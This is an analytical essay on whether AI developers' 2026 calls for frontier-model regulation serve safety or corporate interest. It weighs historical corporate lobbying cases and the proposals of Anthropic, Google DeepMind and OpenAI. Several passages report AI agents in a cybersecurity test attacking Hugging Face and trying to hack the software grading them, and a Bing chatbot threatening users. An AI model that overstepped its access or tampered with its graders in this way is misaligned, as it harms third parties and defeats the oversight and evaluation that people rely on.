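The lawsuit has since produced more records, including private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 and a court unsealed in January 2026. They are mainly about who would control OpenAI and profit from it. They may help explain how OpenAI's leaders thought about money, but they are weak evidence of which laws those leaders wanted.

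### How well outsiders guessed

| Case | What incentives suggested | What private records added | How they became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Protecting market share; reducing legal risk | Worry about image and morale; a plan to divide health groups | Legal settlement |
| DuPont | Selling more expensive substitutes | Its own scientists' warnings; fear of stricter American rules | Interviews with its officials |
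| ExxonMobil | A tax that hurts coal, or one that would never pass | One lobbyist's view that it was a talking point | Undercover recording |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Rules that cost it nothing and might slow Google | A promise to support regulation; a wish to get ahead of Google | Lawsuit |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Duties on uses, not models | A request for exactly that, but no motive | Freedom of information request |

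Reasoning from incentives could have got each company's direction right, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because most of the reasoning came afterwards. The analysts' comments on Philip Morris date from 2007, two years after McDaniel and Malone published their study. Laufer and colleagues' model of developers and specialists appeared three years after OpenAI's paper. Kennard also worked after the event, but measured rivals' costs from the location of coal, which nobody could adjust to fit the result.

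Incentives were less useful for predicting when companies would change position. DuPont had much the same products and management before and after 1986, but the science and the threat of regulation had changed. Incentives were also poor at predicting anything that doesn't appear in a company's accounts, such as Philip Morris's trouble with morale.

Public statements reveal little about disagreements inside a company. At DuPont, a vice-president named Malloy had to persuade colleagues that competitors would announce a withdrawal from CFCs if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. Many Philip Morris employees found the company's new message unconvincing, and some saw it as a threat to profits. Writing that "Philip Morris wanted" something hides these disagreements, as it would for an AI developer whose researchers, lobbyists and investors may want different laws.

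### Which records become public

Private records usually become public because somebody suspects wrongdoing. Suppose that 100 companies support a rule, 50 of them mainly for selfish reasons and 50 mainly out of concern for the public. Suppose also that lawsuits and leaks expose the files of 20% of the selfish companies but only 2% of the others. We would see files from 10 selfish companies and 1 public-spirited one. Judging by those files, 91% of the supporters would seem mainly selfish, when the true figure is 50%.

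Researchers and lawyers also select documents from within an archive. Philip Morris and its competitors released millions of pages, and McDaniel and Malone began their search with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy". Those terms are a sensible way to find strategy papers, but they will miss a note from a worried scientist who uses neither phrase. Lawyers are even more selective, since they choose exhibits to win a case.

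The evidence from DuPont has the opposite bias. Its officials volunteered for the interviews after a treaty that most people considered a success, so they had good reason to present the company well. They still talked about profits, probably because they saw nothing shameful in making them. This makes the commercial account more believable than if it had come from a critic.

The size of the tobacco archive also affects which comparisons people make. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries facing regulation have often tried to delay it by calling for more evidence. They print three such calls, about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and SB 1047 in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but they came from a cancer doctor, a climate sceptic and members of Congress, so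 they reveal little about what companies intended. A call for more evidence can also be reasonable at the time. DuPont made one in the 1970s, and for a few years new research suggested a smaller danger to the ozone layer, until scientists found the ozone hole.

Casper and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize what AI companies choose to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Executives who have watched tobacco companies lose in court also have a reason to put less in writing, so future archives may reveal less than Philip Morris's.

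Even useful records tend to become public late. OpenAI's paper to the EU took nine months to come out, by which time the Parliament had already approved its draft of the AI Act. Altman's 2015 emails took nine years, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 by then.

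## The 2026 calls by leading developers for frontier regulation: a worked analysis

Between June and November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each asked for rules on the most capable AI models. Critics replied that the companies were trying to capture their future regulator. The companies' private files may not become public for years, so for now we have to judge the dispute from the proposals and from what the companies do.

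According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, the US government had improvised twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the software grading them. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

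### The summer proposals

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private evaluator that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism", which is unsurprising given Anthropic's disputes with the Trump administration.

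In a July article for the Financial Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and only countries that joined would get access to frontier models.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on July 14 with what The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* calls the most detailed plan yet from a leading figure in AI. He proposes a body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that independent experts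 would hold most of the board seats. The body could also slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on selected tests, not by the computing power used to train them. He would include open-weight and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

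### From testing to slowing down

On September 9, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) would apply them only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. Lehane also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's decision. They covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, chatbots for children, and screening orders for synthetic genes.

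Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. The first step of his plan was to give outside "embedded evaluators" the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Democratic countries would then coordinate how fast their companies advanced, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

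Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk was more guarded, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

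On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to supervise the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying it "may make sense" to put these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

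The developers renewed their calls on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A developer that finished a significantly stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build others. The law would also bar companies from training or deploying models of a certain capability without suitable safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

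Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The same day, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

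### The case for capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses using many small custom models can't. Suppose each assessment costs $2 million. A laboratory that releases four models a year would spend 0.02% of its $40 billion revenue on assessments, while a firm with 25 custom models would spend half of its $100 million revenue.

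In September, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson made a broader case in Townhall, noting that Amodei asked for audits, which cost a large company little, but said nothing about product liability, which grows with use. Based on the economics of rivals' costs, we would expect this combination from an incumbent seeking protection.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that the real target of the proposed regulation is open-weight models, the cheapest competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's plans for China would also hurt some of these competitors. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the plans include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

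The magazine's other main argument is that cooperation between the leading laboratories could weaken competition. Amodei wants a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. If they used it to agree on how fast to improve their models, each could spend less on the next one without fear of being overtaken. Developers would benefit from escaping the race, but customers might see the agreement as a cartel.

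Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. Sacks says it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

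Some people who want strict regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks public fear has made it impossible for technology companies to oppose all regulation, so they are trying to get into "the driver's seat". Her explanation doesn't require any harm to competitors, because a company could seek that position just to get a milder law.

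### Checking the charge

The complaint about liability is out of date for Anthropic. Amodei's November essay says that regulation shouldn't weaken existing liability and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote the essay ten weeks after Erickson's column, so the criticism may have influenced him. The complaint applies better to OpenAI. Lehane's paper doesn't mention liability, and OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill that would shield developers from much of their liability.

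Erickson also gets the effect of thresholds wrong. He says that if approval depends on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". But only developers above the threshold have to obtain approval, so start-ups below it are exempt. This is the exempt-entrant case from the section on economic theory, in which the incumbent does worst.

The critics have a stronger case on open weights. Lehane says that frontier policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name", but Amodei's June essay doesn't mention open models. Amodei says the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a cautious regulator would have to be stricter with open models before release. This would benefit Anthropic commercially, but anyone worried about biological weapons would want it too.

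METR's list of publications confirms that it has worked closely with Anthropic, including on several reviews of the company's risk reports, but doesn't settle the claims about funding. It also shows that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic might not have published that. Shared donors are a reason for disclosure and for using more than one evaluator. Accenture's reported contract seems a more serious conflict, because Accenture could lose money by reporting bad news. The yearly audits in Illinois create the same problem, since developers hire their own auditors.

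Erickson wrongly says that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn led the round and that Moskovitz participated. The correction barely affects Erickson's argument, because Tallinn also funds safety groups.

### The developers' defence

All three companies say they would spare small firms. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should create fewer hurdles for companies far from the frontier. Most of the small custom models Sacks wants to protect would fall below any computing threshold near today's frontier. His objection would apply if a law treated a firm that adapted a very large open-weight model as that model's developer. Amodei's June essay doesn't specify who would be responsible in that case, so Sacks has found a real gap, but legislators could close it with one clause.

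The proposals would also delay the companies' own products. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

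A slowdown at the frontier could even help the rivals that critics want to protect. Erickson puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones and worries that regulation would preserve the gap. If Meta kept its pace while Anthropic waited six weeks, the gap would shrink to about two and a half months. The law would preserve the gap only if it slowed Meta too.

People with no stake in a frontier laboratory share some of the developers' concerns. Three experts discussed Hassabis's plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), they found five serious design problems but didn't think these justified delaying regulation. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and wants stronger enforcement. Their agreement with the developers makes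 the danger more credible but, as with Yandle's Baptists, it is little evidence of the companies' motives.

The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the capture story. He says capture usually happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the debate over AI and distrusts the industry. He is right about the essays, but less so about the draft bill that Anthropic gave privately to congressional offices.

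The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture investor and advised an administration that wanted developers to press ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Chinese state media accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Chinese developers would lose from the export controls he advocates. These interests don't make the critics wrong. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of his column and concluded that the company seemed to be seeking regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion isn't an admission by Anthropic, because a chatbot can assemble a persuasive case for almost any position.

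### Applying the same steps to each company

The analysis below applies the same seven steps to each company's proposals. The first six concern facts that outsiders can check, and the table gives the results. The seventh is to work out what the company would have said if it were seeking protection from rivals, a way out of the race, a milder law than it would otherwise face, or safety for its own sake.

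| Step | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and threshold | Models above a computing threshold | Models with high test scores, and the laboratories that make them | A "handful" of laboratories; limits based on capability |
| Who pays, and how the cost scales | Developers; audits are mostly fixed costs, while delays cost more as sales grow | Laboratories fund the body; a 30-day wait costs most where most sales are waiting | Developers; safeguards probably cost more as models improve |
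| Who gains relative to whom | Closed developers over open-weight ones; followers over the leader | Closed developers over open-weight ones, including those that train cheaply | American closed developers over foreign and open-weight ones |
| What is left out | Any special treatment of open models | A way to make Chinese developers comply | Liability; in November, also an enforcer and penalties |
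| What it already does unasked | Embedded evaluators; a six-week delay; a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve others | Risk reports for some models | Embedded evaluators; a pause in September; published measurements of capability |
| What it funds | Public First, which wants stricter rules | Lobbying on many subjects | Federal lobbying; Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future |

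### Anthropic

The 60- to 90-day wait is hard to explain as protection for a market leader. Suppose the leader's new model makes its research three times as fast as people working alone, and its old model twice as fast. A follower's new model makes its research twice as fast, and its old model 1.5 times as fast. Over a 90-day wait, the leader loses the equivalent of 90 × (3 − 2) = 90 days of unaided research, and the follower loses 90 × (2 − 1.5) = 45. The leader therefore loses half its advantage from using AI in research during that time. The result could reverse if the follower had more to gain from its new model, but Anthropic would be taking a large risk by asking for this rule just to stay ahead.

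The proposed wait is much more consistent with wanting to escape the race. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, and it wants the law to make everyone wait four to six times as long. A company would propose this if it were willing to slow down further only when its rivals did too, whether it was worried about profit or catastrophe. The savings from slowing down may be smaller than The American Conservative suggests, because Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it trains new models.

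Amodei's June proposal is better evidence of concern about safety, because Anthropic asked the government to take the power to block its products only months after that government had banned it from the Pentagon. But Anthropic's October draft bill weakened the proposal by requiring a judge's approval and letting evaluators certify themselves. In November, after the leak and the Democrats' election victory, Amodei again supported government oversight of evaluators and wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law "in most areas".

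The draft deserves at least as much weight as the essays, because Anthropic didn't expect the public to read it. It is more consistent with Anthropic wanting a milder law than either essay is. The company may have been bargaining or guarding against a hostile president, but someone who read only the essays would overestimate how consistently it wanted a strong regulator.

Anthropic's voluntary steps are weaker than they sound. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay and will make up some of the lost time. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but they had fallen the week before and other news came out that day, so we can't tell whether investors thought the delay was expensive.

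Anthropic's gifts to Public First support the view that it wants federal rules with some force, but they reveal little about why.

### Google DeepMind

Hassabis wrote shortly after the government had shown that it could restrict a new model with little warning. A 30-day review is a small burden if it overlaps with tests the developer would run anyway, and it makes a sudden intervention less likely. Google would have good reason to want such a review even if it neither reduced the danger nor hurt any competitor.

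If Google mainly wanted to keep out start-ups, it would probably have asked for compulsory reviews from the beginning, with no exemption. Hassabis's threshold, which is based on test scores, is more worrying for open-weight developers. Unlike a computing threshold, it would cover a highly capable model that someone had trained cheaply, for example by distillation. There is an obvious safety reason for this, since a cheaply trained model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. It would also bring some of Google's low-cost competitors under the same review as Google.

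Industry funding is the weakest part of the design. The experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warned that it creates a conflict of interest from the start and could lead to standards that suit the companies. An independent majority on the board would reduce the problem, but the board would still need the companies' money and, at first, their voluntary cooperation. A developer concerned only with safety might accept this as the quickest way to begin, but one that wanted a lenient regulator would also find the arrangement attractive for as long as it lasted. We should therefore learn more about Google's motives from how quickly it wants reviews to become compulsory than from the original proposal.

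Google also has less of a record to check than the other two. Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Google has no known delays like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* lists duties he would encourage frontier laboratories to adopt, such as stronger cybersecurity and more safety research. Big developers already do much of this, so the duties would add little burden.

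### OpenAI

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025, Lehane said it was time to accelerate AI policy for the Trump era. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a wider shift among the top companies, from begging for regulation to promoting growth. Eighteen months later, Lehane was asking for compulsory rules. The Hugging Face attack could have changed OpenAI's view of the danger. But it also damaged the company's reputation and made regulation more likely, so Kak's explanation also predicts this change in position.

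Lehane now says that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but the company leaned towards opposing the bill in 2025 and praised it only after it passed. Amodei lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, although the company's only known comments on it by November 2025 were critical. Both companies may have come to support these laws later, but neither statement reliably shows what they wanted while legislators were still deciding.

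Some of OpenAI's other endorsements are more informative. It now supports independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, which counts against the idea that it opposed outside evaluations in California only because a state would require them. It also endorsed California's SB 1119, which would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for chatbots used by children. OpenAI has a large consumer business, so its narrow interest would be to resist such a rule. But it endorsed the bill only after the legislature had passed it, and ChatGPT already had some similar protections.

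Another request fits a concern for safety better than a wish for protection from rivals. Lehane wants developers to notify an organisation promptly if their models break through its security and access protected systems. OpenAI's own agents had broken into protected systems two months earlier, so the rule would cover the kind of accident that had embarrassed the company. Promising to report future accidents is also good public relations, but a legal duty would be harder to abandon once public attention had passed.

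Altman's forum would help closed American developers, whatever his reason for proposing it. The forum relies on withholding frontier models from countries that don't join, but anyone can download an open-weight model. The more capable those models become, the less a country loses by staying out. A government that took the forum seriously would therefore have a reason to restrict open-weight models, which conflicts with Lehane's promise to leave room for them.

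The November proposal commits OpenAI to much less than Lehane's did. It names no enforcer or penalty. It suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a regulator would need one agreed method before it could compare their results. OpenAI has, however, promised to publish its own results, which would give outsiders information they lacked before.

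Brockman signed this proposal after giving his own money to Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. His views may have changed along with the company's, but OpenAI hasn't backed its new position with donations comparable to those Anthropic has made to Leading the Future's opponents.

### Verdicts

In this table, "moderate" confidence means about a 70% chance that the named explanation is the most important one, and "low" means about 50%. Both percentages are estimates based on judgment.

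| Proposal | Explanation that fits best | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency, June | Concern about safety | Low, because of the October draft | Anthropic again backs a bill that makes dangerous models harder to block |
| Amodei's rules on pace, September and November | Escape from the race, for selfish or public-spirited reasons | Moderate | It asks to cover firms far from the frontier, or wants an antitrust exemption that extends to prices |
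| Hassabis's standards body, July | A milder and more predictable rule than sudden government intervention | Moderate | Google supports public funding and compulsory reviews from the start |
| Altman's international forum, July | An advantage for American closed developers | Low | OpenAI supports giving member countries open-weight frontier models |
| Lehane's national requirements, September | A milder law, once some law had become likely | Low | OpenAI supports strict audits and full liability in the same federal bill |
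| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | None clearly, because the proposal commits OpenAI to so little | Low | OpenAI names an enforcer and accepts a threshold that would stop its own next model |
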